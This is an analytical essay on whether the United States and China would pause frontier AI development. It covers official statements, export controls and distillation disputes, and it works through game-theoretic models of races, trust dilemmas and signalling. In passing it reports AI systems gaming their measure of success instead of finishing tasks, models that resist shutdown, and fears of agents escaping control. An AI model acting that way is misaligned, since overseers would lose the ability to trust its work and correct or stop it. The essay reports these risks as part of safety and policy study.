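The strongest American argument against restraint is that China would never hold back. Trump has come close to saying this, though not as an accusation. He wrote of his wish to leave AI where it is, "That is China's position also." Hours later Xi stood beside him and called for AI to stay under human control, and the two differed in the same way when they met in Shenzhen in November, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). The two accounts of China's position can both be true, because Xi did not ask for a halt, but Trump's leaves out the call for human control, which an agreement could build on.

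Amodei's view is more conditional. He does not want the United States to slow down while China speeds up, and he wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He therefore wants Washington to keep its restrictions on selling China advanced chips and the machines that make them. He also wrote that pacing AI globally "will require cooperation with China", which implies he thinks China could agree to it.

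Tse offers some evidence against the strongest claim. He says Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks of AI and differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised". He knows the Chinese side well, but his organisation exists partly to encourage this kind of agreement. He was also speaking about experts, and China's leaders could accept their experts' account of the danger and still decide that falling further behind was worse.

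### What China thinks the slowdown is for

Chinese state media took Amodei's essay as an attempt to hold China back. The Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook". China Daily described the agreement between Amodei, Altman and Musk as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and compared it to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* cites both editorials.

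Their suspicion has some basis. Amodei asked for a slowdown and for continued restrictions on China in the same essay. Chinese models are several months behind, so a joint pause would preserve the American lead even if everyone kept to it. A Chinese official could sincerely fear losing control of AI and still dislike that bargain.

But the editorial writers treated the companies and Washington as partners in one plan, even though Trump was dismissing the companies' proposal at about the same time. Either they misread American politics or they found the simpler story more useful. Editorials in state media are also a less reliable guide to the leadership's thinking than ministry statements. Still, the Global Times did not deny the danger. It used the danger to argue for including China, saying that shutting the country out of AI innovation would raise "risks of loss of control".

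Some Chinese scientists read the Americans more charitably. In an interview in *当AI开始自己升级自己，人类如何握住方向盘？* (张, 2026), Ma Xingjun, who studies AI safety at Fudan University in Shanghai, said the calls to slow down probably arose because developers feared spending heavily for disappointing results and feared that a powerful agent might escape and do damage through cyberattacks. He thinks talk of AI doom is exaggerated because AI is still a tool, but says safety has to advance together with capability. In his own research, he has found AI systems changing the measure of success instead of finishing the task.

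China's security services worry instead about the threat from American models. On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure. A Chinese power company might be unable, at least at first, to tell an escaped American agent from an attack by American intelligence. Chen's fear could lead Beijing to want better American safeguards, but it could just as easily lead it to want equally strong models of its own.

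### Chips and copied models

American export controls limit China's access to the most advanced AI chips. Their supporters in Washington believe they protect a lead that gives American developers time to be careful, while Beijing sees them as an attack on development. Version 3.0 of the framework lists the export controls of "individual countries" as a safety risk in their own right, because they could cut off supplies of chips and software. It thus presents American policy as part of the danger, alongside models that resist shutdown. Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests at his September meeting with Trump.

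The Trump administration has sent a mixed message about export controls. In 2025 it let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, resume selling its H20 chip to China, which angered many national security experts in Washington, as Phenomenal World recounts. If export controls can be traded away for other benefits, Chinese officials have grounds to doubt that the controls were ever meant for safety. American critics of the sales conclude that their own government is giving up its lead.

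The controls may also achieve less than either side supposes. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points to reports of widespread smuggling, including through Malaysia and Singapore, and to developers who get better results from the same chips by improving their methods. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* focuses more on the risk of how China might react. It describes a snowball effect in which harsher American measures lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan.

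The two governments similarly disagree about distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. In September 2026, three American agencies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency, accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of models such as Claude and GPT through distillation. China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly.

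For American officials, the accusation that Chinese developers copy American models is a reason not to trust Chinese promises. But it is in tension with the fear that China would race ahead during an American pause. If Chinese developers depend on copying, a pause would leave them less to copy, and their progress should slow too. Nobody outside the companies knows how much they depend on copying.

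The analyst Lizzi C. Lee told the Associated Press that each country wants to make sure the other "cannot establish a tech chokepoint over them". If she is right, the mistrust is not mainly about loss of control, so reassurance about safety alone would not remove it.

### How much public statements can prove

Xi's remarks that AI must stay under human control could reflect a fear of losing control of it, but they would also suit a government that wanted its rival to slow down while it caught up, or one that wanted to look responsible. Roytburg observes that Xi's language lets Beijing present itself as the responsible party. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

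Sheehan and Singer learn more by asking whom a document is for. Version 2.0 of the framework came with an official English translation, and its drafters tied it to China's diplomacy. But the CAC released it during a cybersecurity week in China rather than at the United Nations meetings a week later, and the first version had already led to new Chinese standards. They conclude that the main audience was domestic, which makes it more likely that the drafters meant what they wrote. The main audience for version 3.0 is harder to identify. It is also in both languages, and it came out ten days before Xi met Trump.

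The same caution applies to Washington. A president who talks of winning may be addressing voters, investors or the other side's negotiators. Bessent's proposal suggests someone in the administration takes AI incidents seriously, but incidents that threaten national security include plenty of ordinary hacking, not only loss of control.

Some common judgements therefore rest on very little evidence. The view that the White House does not fear loss of control depends heavily on the remarks of one man, who has spoken both for and against guardrails. The view that China's leaders do fear it depends on a few phrases from Xi and on documents that experts drafted for a regulator. There is even less evidence of what each government thinks the other believes. Trump has directly claimed to know China's position, but he did so while defending his own policy. The Chinese editorials are about American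 motives and barely address whether anyone in the White House fears loss of control.

### What the scientists have agreed

Scientists from the two countries have found it easier to agree. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring senior Chinese researchers together with colleagues from the United States and elsewhere. At a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, participants signed the "Shanghai Consensus", which calls for red lines, or limits that AI systems must not cross, and for research into systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has warned about AI for years, met privately with Chinese officials around that time.

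Some of the Chinese scientists who share these worries have access to the leadership. Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo, the party's top decision-making group, on AI in April 2025. That July he warned publicly that recursive self-improvement could lead to loss of control, and a similar warning appears in the preface to version 3.0. That warning may not have come from him, since American companies were saying much the same by then. China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025.

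Advisers can have access to officials without influencing them. They can also accept the danger and still put it off, as the state-affiliated think tank did when it gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority. The scientists' agreement is also narrower than it may appear, because someone can support red lines but oppose a pause if they expect testing to reveal when a system is getting close to a red line. That view is closer to China's official position, as CNA describes it, that AI is powerful but governable through technical standards, regulation and state oversight. An American and a Chinese regulator may fear the same accident, but the American may want frontier development to stop while the regulator wants better circuit breakers.

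## If both want to avoid it, why might they race anyway?

Two governments can fear the same catastrophe, agree that a joint pause would make it less likely, and still race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both prefer a joint pause to a joint race. In a trust dilemma (also called a stag hunt or assurance game), each side prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. They race only if they don't trust each other to pause.

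The remedies differ too. In a trust dilemma, the governments can avoid a race by each promising to pause as long as the other does, provided they believe each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same promises would not hold, because each government would break its promise even if it were certain that the other would keep its own. Both would then need something that makes racing less rewarding, such as a penalty.

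### Cutting corners to get ahead

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and influential model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each chooses how many safety precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down. The fastest team wins, and its level of safety is the chance that everyone avoids disaster. A team can improve its chance of winning by dropping some precautions, but its competitors can do the same. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on this model, describes the result as a race to the bottom on safety.

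How much risk the teams take depends partly on their "enmity", or how much each minds losing to another. A safe win is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a safe defeat is worth 1 minus the enmity. With no enmity, a team does not mind who wins as long as the winner is careful. With an enmity of 1, a safe defeat is as bad as a disaster, so a team that is about to lose would be no worse off if it took risks and caused a disaster.

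The abstract of *Racing to the precipice* reports that more teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Information about the other teams can also increase it. One likely reason is that a team that knows it is slightly behind can see how many precautions it would have to drop to take the lead. This is a problem for Sarah Kreps's proposal to make the race safer by developing AI openly. It is less of a problem for a pause, because a government might be able to learn that its rival has stopped without learning how good the rival's systems are.

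The teams in this model choose how carefully to race, but they cannot choose to stop. The two dilemmas add that choice.

### Racing whatever the rival does

Opponents of a pause usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calls this the prevailing view and disputes it. It cites the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, which argued against a ban on superintelligence by pointing out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan to reach it, with more than $53 billion of investment. The institute concluded that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". But pausing alone is also a bad idea in a trust dilemma, so to show that this is a prisoner's dilemma, the institute would have to argue that the United States should race even if China had stopped.

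*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives a prisoner's dilemma from a formula in which a country's security equals its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. By that measure, a country that pauses while its rival races is bound to lose. The paper leaves catastrophe out of the formula because it treats strategic defeat as an immediate danger and misaligned AI as a more distant one. Governments may well think that way, but a formula without catastrophe cannot show whether the fear of one would change their choice.

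A model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, includes both dangers. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and full strategic control is worth 4 more. If both countries pause or both race, they share control equally, so a country that survives gets 3. If only one races, it gets all the control, for a total of 5, while its rival gets 1. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's total, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A catastrophe wipes out the value of both survival and control, but these amounts are still subtracted.

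Gan puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both do. After accounting for these risks, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause and 3.2 if it races alone, so it would race if it expected the other to pause. It would also race if it expected the other to race, because its payoff is 1.0 if both race and 0.6 if it pauses alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race even though each would be better off if both paused. Gan uses it to work out how much monitoring an agreement would need.

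The result depends on how dangerous racing is. To see how, suppose that the chance of catastrophe is the same, p, whether one country races or both do, and that it stays at 10% if both pause. (Gan does not make this simplification or draw the conclusions below, and the values are illustrative. He says that no evidence guides his figures for survival and control.) The payoffs for each country are then:

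- 2.5 if both pause
- 5(1 − p) − 0.8 if it races alone
- 3(1 − p) − 0.8 if both race
- (1 − p) − 0.2 if it pauses alone

If p is 20%, one country's payoffs are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **Race** | 3.2 | 1.6 |

Racing gives each country a higher payoff whether the other races or pauses. Both therefore race and get 1.6 each, although they would get 2.5 each if both paused. Both want to avoid catastrophe and know that racing doubles the chance of one, but the advantage of being the only country to race outweighs the extra risk.

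### When the fear is large enough

If p is 50%, the payoffs look different:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| **Race** | 1.7 | 0.7 |

If its rival pauses, a country now does better by pausing too. But if its rival races, it still does better by racing, because its chance of survival is 50% either way and racing gives it half the control instead of none. This is a trust dilemma with two equilibria, a joint pause and a joint race, and the countries could get stuck in the race even though both would be better off with the pause.

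The change comes when p reaches 34%. Racing against a rival that pauses is worthwhile only if 5(1 − p) − 0.8 > 2.5, which simplifies to p < 0.34.

A further change comes at 70%. If the rival races, racing is better than pausing only when 3(1 − p) − 0.8 is more than (1 − p) − 0.2. This simplifies to 2(1 − p) > 0.6, so p must be below 0.70. Above that, pausing is best whatever the rival does. If p is 80%, for example, a country whose rival is racing gets 0 by pausing and loses 0.2 by racing.

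A shared fear of catastrophe therefore changes the game only if it is strong enough. With these values, two governments that both put the risk at 15% would still race, and neither would be misjudging its own interests. The limits also rise with the size of the prize. They would be 20% and 40% if control were worth 2 instead of 4, and about 43% and 85% if it were worth 8.

Katzke and Futerman are the best-known defenders of the view that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They argue that if building it carries a "non-negligible" chance of causing a war, a loss of control or the collapse of a country's political system, neither country would want to build it unless the other did. The payoff table in their paper doesn't quite match this argument. Each country gets 10 if both pause and 1 if both race. If only one pauses, the table, read in the usual way with the row player's payoff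 first, gives 2 to the country that pauses and 0 to the one that races. Pausing would then be best whatever the other country did, so trust would not matter. The game is a trust dilemma only if the lone pauser gets 0 and the lone racer gets 2, which is presumably what they meant.

A "non-negligible" risk is a much lower threshold than 34%. Katzke and Futerman can set it so low because they assume that states care above all about their own security. Such a state would see no benefit in having all the control instead of an equal share. In the worked example, racing alone would then be worth no more than a joint race, at most 1.9. The state would always pause if it expected its rival to, so there would be no prisoner's dilemma.

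Much of the disagreement between the two camps is therefore about motives. A government that wants AI mainly to avoid being dominated is probably in a trust dilemma even if it thinks the risk is modest. A government that also wants to dominate would have to think the risk was much greater before it held back. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which kind of government they were looking at, since both kinds race when they expect their rival to race.

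Gan connects the problem to the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make its rival less safe and provoke a response. A government that speeds up its AI programme purely as a precaution gives its rival a reason to do the same. Katzke and Futerman doubt that public promises alone could prevent this. A state that breaks its word damages its reputation, but it would accept that if it thought its survival was at stake.

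### Do other models agree?

In other models too, both sides race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high, and either outcome is possible in between. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game by Domingos and Han in which two companies choose in each round between safe development, which moves them forward by 1, and unsafe development, which moves them forward by 1.5. Unsafe choices put a company at risk of losing everything at the end, and each one adds to the risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates the equilibria of a similar game for companies that always make the same choice. Both companies choose unsafe development if the maximum risk is below about 52%, and both choose safe development if it is above about 92%. In between, either outcome is stable.

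These percentages are not comparable with 34% and 70%, because the payoffs are different. Also, an unsafe company in Domingos and Han's game risks only its own payoff, whereas an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten everyone. Still, the pattern does not depend on Gan's particular numbers.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that can change speed at any moment, from a complete stop to full speed. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and holding back are equilibria. Greater danger, more patience and faster safety research all favour holding back, but racing remains an equilibrium even when safety research can move almost as fast as the fastest development. Two companies that are level with each other will pause only before their systems get too far beyond what safety research can handle, and after that point they race. If governments behaved the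 same way, a pause that came too late might not hold.

All this assumes that a second racer adds little danger. If it adds a lot, the two countries can instead be in what game theorists call a game of chicken, where each wants to be the one that races, and whichever starts first can expect the other to stay out. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30% if one country races and 60% if both do. In Gan's formulas, a country then gets a payoff of 2.7 by racing alone, slightly more than the 2.5 it gets from a joint pause. But if its rival is already racing, it gets 0.5 by pausing and only 0.4 by joining in.

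Gan finds something similar using the risks from the scenario behind his paper, in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. For about the first six months of a pause, the leading country would rather keep waiting than respond to a secret advance by its rival. A reckless country may therefore get away with starting a very dangerous race.

### When one country is ahead

The worked example treats the two countries as equals, although American companies lead by several months. Roussel and colleagues instead model a frontrunner and a laggard, each of which either races or pauses. A pause in their model is a delay to make the technology safe, after which one of the two countries still wins.

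The outcome depends on four quantities. The capability gap combines factors such as computing power, research progress and the size of the economy, and it determines how likely the frontrunner is to win. The winner's advantage ranges from 0, where the loser does just as well, to 1, where the winner takes everything. Technological uncertainty is doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence, and it makes speed matter less. The fourth quantity is the harm from losing control, which Roussel and colleagues measure relative to the benefit of a safe win, so a value of 2 means that a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

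They also assume a 15% chance that a country that wins by racing causes a catastrophe, and no chance if it wins after pausing. The 15% is a judgement. They cite the survey by Katja Grace and colleagues and an older one that put the risk of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31%, but the 15% figure comes from neither.

Roussel and colleagues find four possible situations, which they call worlds. In "safe harmony" both countries pause. In "preemption" both race, because each fears its rival's victory more than a catastrophe. In "trust" they face a trust dilemma and might both pause or both race. In "subversion" the leading country pauses and the trailing one races, hoping to overtake it.

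The table applies their formulas to three sizes of lead, assuming that the winner takes everything and that there is little technological uncertainty. The figures are the levels of harm from losing control at which each situation arises.

| Frontrunner's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (parity) | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
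| 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 95% | never | never | below 3.9 | above 3.9 |

When the countries are level, a joint race remains possible until a catastrophe is almost nine times as bad as a safe win is good, because that is when speed most affects who wins. A country that races against a pausing rival raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%, and one that pauses alone sees its chance fall to 18%. Speed matters much less to a frontrunner with a 95% chance. Racing would add only about four points, and it would still have an 82% chance if it paused while the laggard raced.

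A laggard still has a reason to race when its rival has a clear lead, because it can raise its chance of winning from 5% to 18% by racing while the leader does not. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development* reports a similar finding. But a catastrophe is much less likely when only the laggard races. The laggard wins 18% of the time and causes a catastrophe in 15% of those cases, so the total risk is about 3%, compared with 15% when both race. This gives some support to Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that a healthy lead leaves room for caution. However, the result assumes that the race stops as soon as one country wins. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser might go on to build its own superintelligence and lose control of it.

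It's not clear which row of the table describes the United States and China. The capability gap has no agreed unit, so a lead of seven months or a fivefold advantage in computing power can't be converted into a chance of winning.

These thresholds also depend on the other two quantities. If the winner's advantage at parity is 0.7 instead of 1, the trust dilemma begins at a cost of about 0.8 and a joint pause is certain above 5.9. Doubling the technological uncertainty has a larger effect, making a joint pause certain above 2.2.

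Roussel and colleagues get a trust dilemma at a 15% risk, whereas Gan's values require 34%. The main reason is that they allow a catastrophe to be much worse than defeat. In Gan's example, a country gets 1 if defeated and 0 in a catastrophe, a small difference compared with the 5 it gets as sole winner. On the scale Roussel and colleagues use, the harm from losing control in his example is only 0.25. If survival were worth a little over 5.3 instead of 1, and a pause were perfectly safe, his formulas would also give a trust dilemma at 15%. A government that thinks a catastrophe unlikely can therefore still change its choice if it thinks one would be bad enough.

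Roussel and colleagues believe that governments are growing more afraid, so a moratorium may be closer than most people assume. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety and the government safety institutes that followed. Most of the official actions they list date from 2023 and 2024, before President Trump returned to office, and his administration has since moved away from regulation. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

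### What the simpler models leave out

In the models of Gan and of Roussel and colleagues, a country gains from AI only at the end. But better AI also brings money and military strength along the way, and a country that pauses gives up some of both. Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon allow for this in a 2026 RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. According to Roussel and colleagues, the report combines the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma in one model, and compares states' strategies based on the returns on AI before AGI arrives and on beliefs about AGI's costs and timing. Earlier returns should make pausing less attractive, even to a government that thinks superintelligence is decades away.

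Most of these models also treat each country as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American government also has to win an election at home every four years, which may lead it to choose differently from a country planning for the long term. Most of the models also assume that both countries face the same known harm from losing control. If the two governments have different private estimates of the danger, neither can be sure which game the other thinks it is playing.

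### What people do when they play the race

Formulas show what a consistent player would do, but people are not always consistent. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players in four teams, which played two governments and two technology companies, such as the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent.

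Each turn, every team committed to its moves before knowing what the others had chosen. A team could take two policy actions, such as negotiating a treaty or launching a cyberattack, and it divided its research effort between making AI more capable and making it safer. It could keep some of this secret. A facilitator decided what happened next, partly by rolling dice. The goal was "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. If a team built it, another dice roll determined whether it was safe.

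When research was public, the companies almost always raced. They told governments how important safety was but often neglected it themselves until near the end. Several teams often finished on the same final turn. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

The players agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly in only a few games. The facilitator sometimes then asked each party in secret whether it wanted to keep or break the agreement, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity broke it. Agreements also tended to weaken when American players moved from a Democratic to a Republican president. In almost every game, the facilitator also offered the team about to deploy its AI the chance to delay for safety, but no team ever took it.

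This happened even though many players understood the danger. At least 39 of the 43 games included people working in, or training for, AI development or governance. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found that games tended to end better when players paused before reaching AGI, though they call such caution "perhaps less realistic".

The games are consistent with the idea that fear alone does not stop a race, but they can't show which dilemma the players were in. A player who breaks an agreement to get ahead makes the same move as one who breaks it because he expects the other side to break it, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not separate the two motives.

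The game itself also encouraged racing. Each team had its own victory conditions, the designers deliberately made AI progress faster than they actually expected, and players faced no real consequences if the world ended. To win a game, someone might take a risk they would never take in office.

The evidence also comes from a small group of people. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions and then wrote about what they saw. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players were young, well-educated Europeans and North Americans, and five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be unusually worried about AI. Those who played the Chinese government usually made it at least as careful about safety as the American one, which shows only how some Western players imagine Beijing would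 behave.

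## How does doubt about the other side's beliefs change the outcome?

In a trust dilemma, whether each government pauses or races depends not only on the payoffs but also on how dangerous it thinks racing is and what it expects its rival to do. To predict the rival's choice, a government therefore has to form nested beliefs, which are beliefs about what the rival believes, including what the rival thinks the government itself believes.

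### Two governments that agree on the danger

In the worked example based on Gan's payoff formulas, suppose that both governments put the chance that racing ends in catastrophe at 50%. At that level each does best by matching the other, pausing if it pauses and racing if it races. (Gan assumes a prisoner's dilemma and does not study nested beliefs. The calculations below extend his formulas and are not his results.)

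Suppose Washington wrongly thinks that Beijing puts the risk at only 20%. At that estimate, racing is Beijing's better choice whatever Washington does, so Washington expects Beijing to race and races too. If Beijing makes the same mistake about Washington, both race, although each would have paused if it had expected the other to pause. Each then sees the other racing, which seems to confirm its mistaken belief.

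Correcting that mistake may not be enough. Suppose Washington learns that Beijing's estimate is really 50%, but thinks Beijing still believes the American estimate is 20%. Washington then reasons that Beijing expects the United States to race and will therefore race too, even though it puts the risk at 50%. So Washington races. If Beijing reasons the same way, both race even though each knows the other's estimate of the risk.

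The mistake can also occur at a higher level of beliefs about beliefs. Washington might know that Beijing has the American estimate right, yet suspect that Beijing thinks Washington has the Chinese estimate wrong. Reasoning back down through the levels then leads to the same result. Common knowledge would rule out all such mistakes, because both sides would know both estimates, each would know that the other knew them, and so on without end. A joint pause would then be possible but not guaranteed, because a joint race would still be an equilibrium.

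With these payoffs, a government's beliefs about its rival's beliefs matter only if the governments put the risk between 34% and 70%. Outside that range, each government's best choice is the same whatever its rival does.

### How sure a government has to be

In practice, a government will be unsure whether its rival will pause. Its confidence threshold is the minimum probability of the rival pausing that makes its own pause the better choice.

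At a risk of 50%, a government whose rival pauses does better by 0.8 if it pauses too (2.5 instead of 1.7). If the rival races, the government does worse by 0.4 if it pauses (0.3 instead of 0.7). If q is the probability that the rival pauses, pausing is better when 0.8q > 0.4(1 − q), or when q is more than one-third.

At a risk of 40%, pausing is less attractive. It gains 0.3 if the rival pauses and loses 0.6 if the rival races, so pausing is the better choice only if q, the probability that the rival pauses, is more than two-thirds. For any risk p between 34% and 70%, the threshold for q is (1.4 − 2p) / (3p − 0.3).

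| Estimated chance that racing ends in catastrophe | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|
| 34% | 100% |
| 40% | 67% |
| about 44% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 60% | 13% |
| 70% | 0% |

A fairly small change in the estimated danger can greatly change how much trust a pause requires. For example, raising the estimate from 40% to 50% halves the trust required.

The outcome also depends on trust in a more elaborate model. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes two firms that keep advancing a dangerous technology until they choose to stop for good. Each would prefer to stop if the other did, but suspects that the other may be a "crazy type" that never stops. If the firms trust each other's rationality very little, they race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race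 forever. Fudenberg and Koh note that the model may also apply to countries.

### What a little private doubt does

The two governments' estimates of the danger will never match exactly, because each relies partly on its own experts and secrets. Economists model this with global games, in which each player has a slightly inaccurate private estimate of the payoffs. Carlsson and van Damme (1993) showed in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* that in games with two players and two choices, only one outcome, the "risk-dominant" one, survives as the errors shrink towards zero. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe this as roughly the best response for someone who thinks all the other player's choices are equally likely. Here, each government would choose as if its rival were equally likely to take either option.

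In the worked example, a government that thinks the other is equally likely to pause or not should itself pause only if the risk is above about 44%. Carlsson and van Damme's result implies that the two governments will pause together only if the risk is above that same level. This assumes that the risk is the same for both countries and could lie anywhere from well below 34% to well above 70%. It also assumes that each government's estimate of the risk contains a small error, equally likely to be too high or too low, and that the two estimates are independent for any given level of risk. Finally, it assumes that neither government has other information favouring one level of risk, and that both know all these assumptions hold.

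A government that puts the risk above 70% will pause whatever it expects its rival to do. If its estimate is just below 70%, it thinks there is nearly an even chance that its rival's estimate is above 70%, in which case the rival will pause. At that level of risk it needs very little confidence that the rival will pause, so it pauses too. Governments with slightly lower estimates can then count on those just above them to pause, and the same reasoning applies to successively lower estimates.

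A similar argument runs upwards from 34%. A government whose estimate is just above 34% will pause only if it is almost certain that its rival will too. But there is nearly an even chance that the rival's estimate is below 34%, in which case the rival will race. So the government races, and so do those with slightly higher estimates. The two arguments meet at about 44%, where an even chance that the rival will pause is just enough for a government to pause.

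When the risk is between 34% and 44%, a joint pause is possible if the risk is common knowledge but fails if it isn't. Both governments might be almost certain that the risk is 40%, and almost certain that the other thinks so too, and still race. Between 44% and 70%, private doubt has the opposite effect. The governments could get stuck in a joint race under common knowledge, but they pause if their private estimates differ slightly.

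The 44% figure also depends on how much the governments value control. It would be 25% if control were worth 2 instead of 4, and about 56% if control were worth 8.

Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, explain that only one outcome survives if the players' private information is precise enough relative to what they learn in public. Good public information can bring back both equilibria, because each player knows that the other has seen it. Much of the evidence about AI is public, including surveys of experts and company reports, so 44% is unlikely to be a sharp threshold in practice. Morris and Shin also list the criticism that nobody knows what the private estimates in these models correspond to in real life.

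### Why more messages may not help

The two governments might try to resolve this doubt through private assurances. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed why even a long exchange of assurances can fail to create common knowledge. His game is closely related to an older puzzle in which two generals must attack together but can communicate only through messengers who may not get through.

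To adapt the game to AI, suppose the risk is either 20% or 40%, both seem equally likely beforehand, and only Washington learns which it is. If it is 40%, a computer in Washington sends a message to Beijing. A computer there automatically confirms receipt, the one in Washington confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does.

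If Beijing receives nothing, the risk is probably 20%, so it races. Suppose the risk is 40% and Washington sends its message but gets no confirmation. Either the message or the confirmation was lost. A lost message is slightly more likely, because a confirmation can be lost only if the message arrived. Washington therefore thinks the chance that Beijing received the message is slightly below 50%. It needs to be two-thirds sure that Beijing will pause, so it races.

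Suppose instead that Beijing receives the message and confirms it but hears nothing more. Beijing now knows that the risk is 40%. But its confirmation probably got lost, in which case Washington is racing, so Beijing races too. The same argument applies after ten confirmations or a hundred, so both governments race even though each knows the danger and knows that the other knows it.

Assurances do not fail at every level of danger. If the two possible risks were 20% and 50%, Washington would need to be only one-third sure that Beijing would pause, so a nearly even chance that its message had arrived would be enough. Assurances fail in this example when a government needs better than even odds that its rival will pause. Private doubt prevents a pause in the global game under the same condition.

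*Faulty Communication* finds that Rubinstein's result still holds when the timing of the messages is more realistic, and for larger groups that meet in public but never all at once. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator gives both players the same information instead of leaving one to tell the other. If the mediator's messages are reliable enough, the players can coordinate without anything close to common knowledge. In the AI example with a 40% risk, each message would need less than about a one-in-three chance of getting lost. A scientific panel that briefed both governments on the same evidence might therefore achieve more than a long private correspondence.

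### Precautions that look like threats

Governments also judge one another by what they build. The political scientist Robert Jervis described how one state's precautions can alarm another in his 1978 article "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma". He argued that this dilemma is most dangerous when attacking is easier than defending and preparations for defence look the same as preparations for attack. If the two look different, a state can protect itself without alarming its neighbours, and a state that buys the means of attack reveals its aggressive intent.

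AI seems to do badly on the second count. The same chips can run a bank's software or train a frontier model, and a laboratory that studies advanced models to make AI controllable may look from abroad like one trying to win the AI race. Katzke and Futerman disagree, at least about superintelligence. They expect that a project to build it would be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That is plausible for a government programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but less so for today's American companies, whose frontier research also produces the models they sell.

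Whether attack has the advantage depends on whether the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the others. If James Fearon is right that a nuclear power could protect its deterrent, governments can safely wait to see what their rivals are doing.

Andrew Kydd, another political scientist, argued that a state can show it is trustworthy through costly signals. He called a state trustworthy if it would rather cooperate than exploit a rival that was cooperating. Costly signals are steps that such a state would be willing to take but an untrustworthy one would find too great a sacrifice. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, he applied this idea to the end of the Cold War. In 1988 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut his armed forces by half a million troops without asking for anything in return. A leader who planned to attack Western Europe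 would have been reluctant to do that.

### What a signal would cost a country that meant to race

Ordinary promises are weak evidence of what the other side believes, because someone who hoped to race on alone would also have reason to make them. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that all his competitors would pause, and he answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Both may have been sincere, but their answers alone are not enough to tell.

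The worked example shows how strong this temptation is. Suppose the two governments will race unless one convinces the other that it will pause. A government that puts the risk at 20% gets 1.6 from a joint race and 3.2 if it races while its rival pauses, so it would gain 1.6 by falsely convincing its rival that it will pause. A sincere government that puts the risk at 50% would gain 1.8 by being believed, because it would get 2.5 from a joint pause instead of 0.7 from a joint race. A signal that lowers the payoff of both kinds of government by the same amount can separate them only if that amount is between 1.6 and 1.8. If the sincere government puts the risk at 40%, it gains only 1.5, and no such signal would work. A useful signal should therefore lower a racer's payoff more than that of a government that intends to pause.

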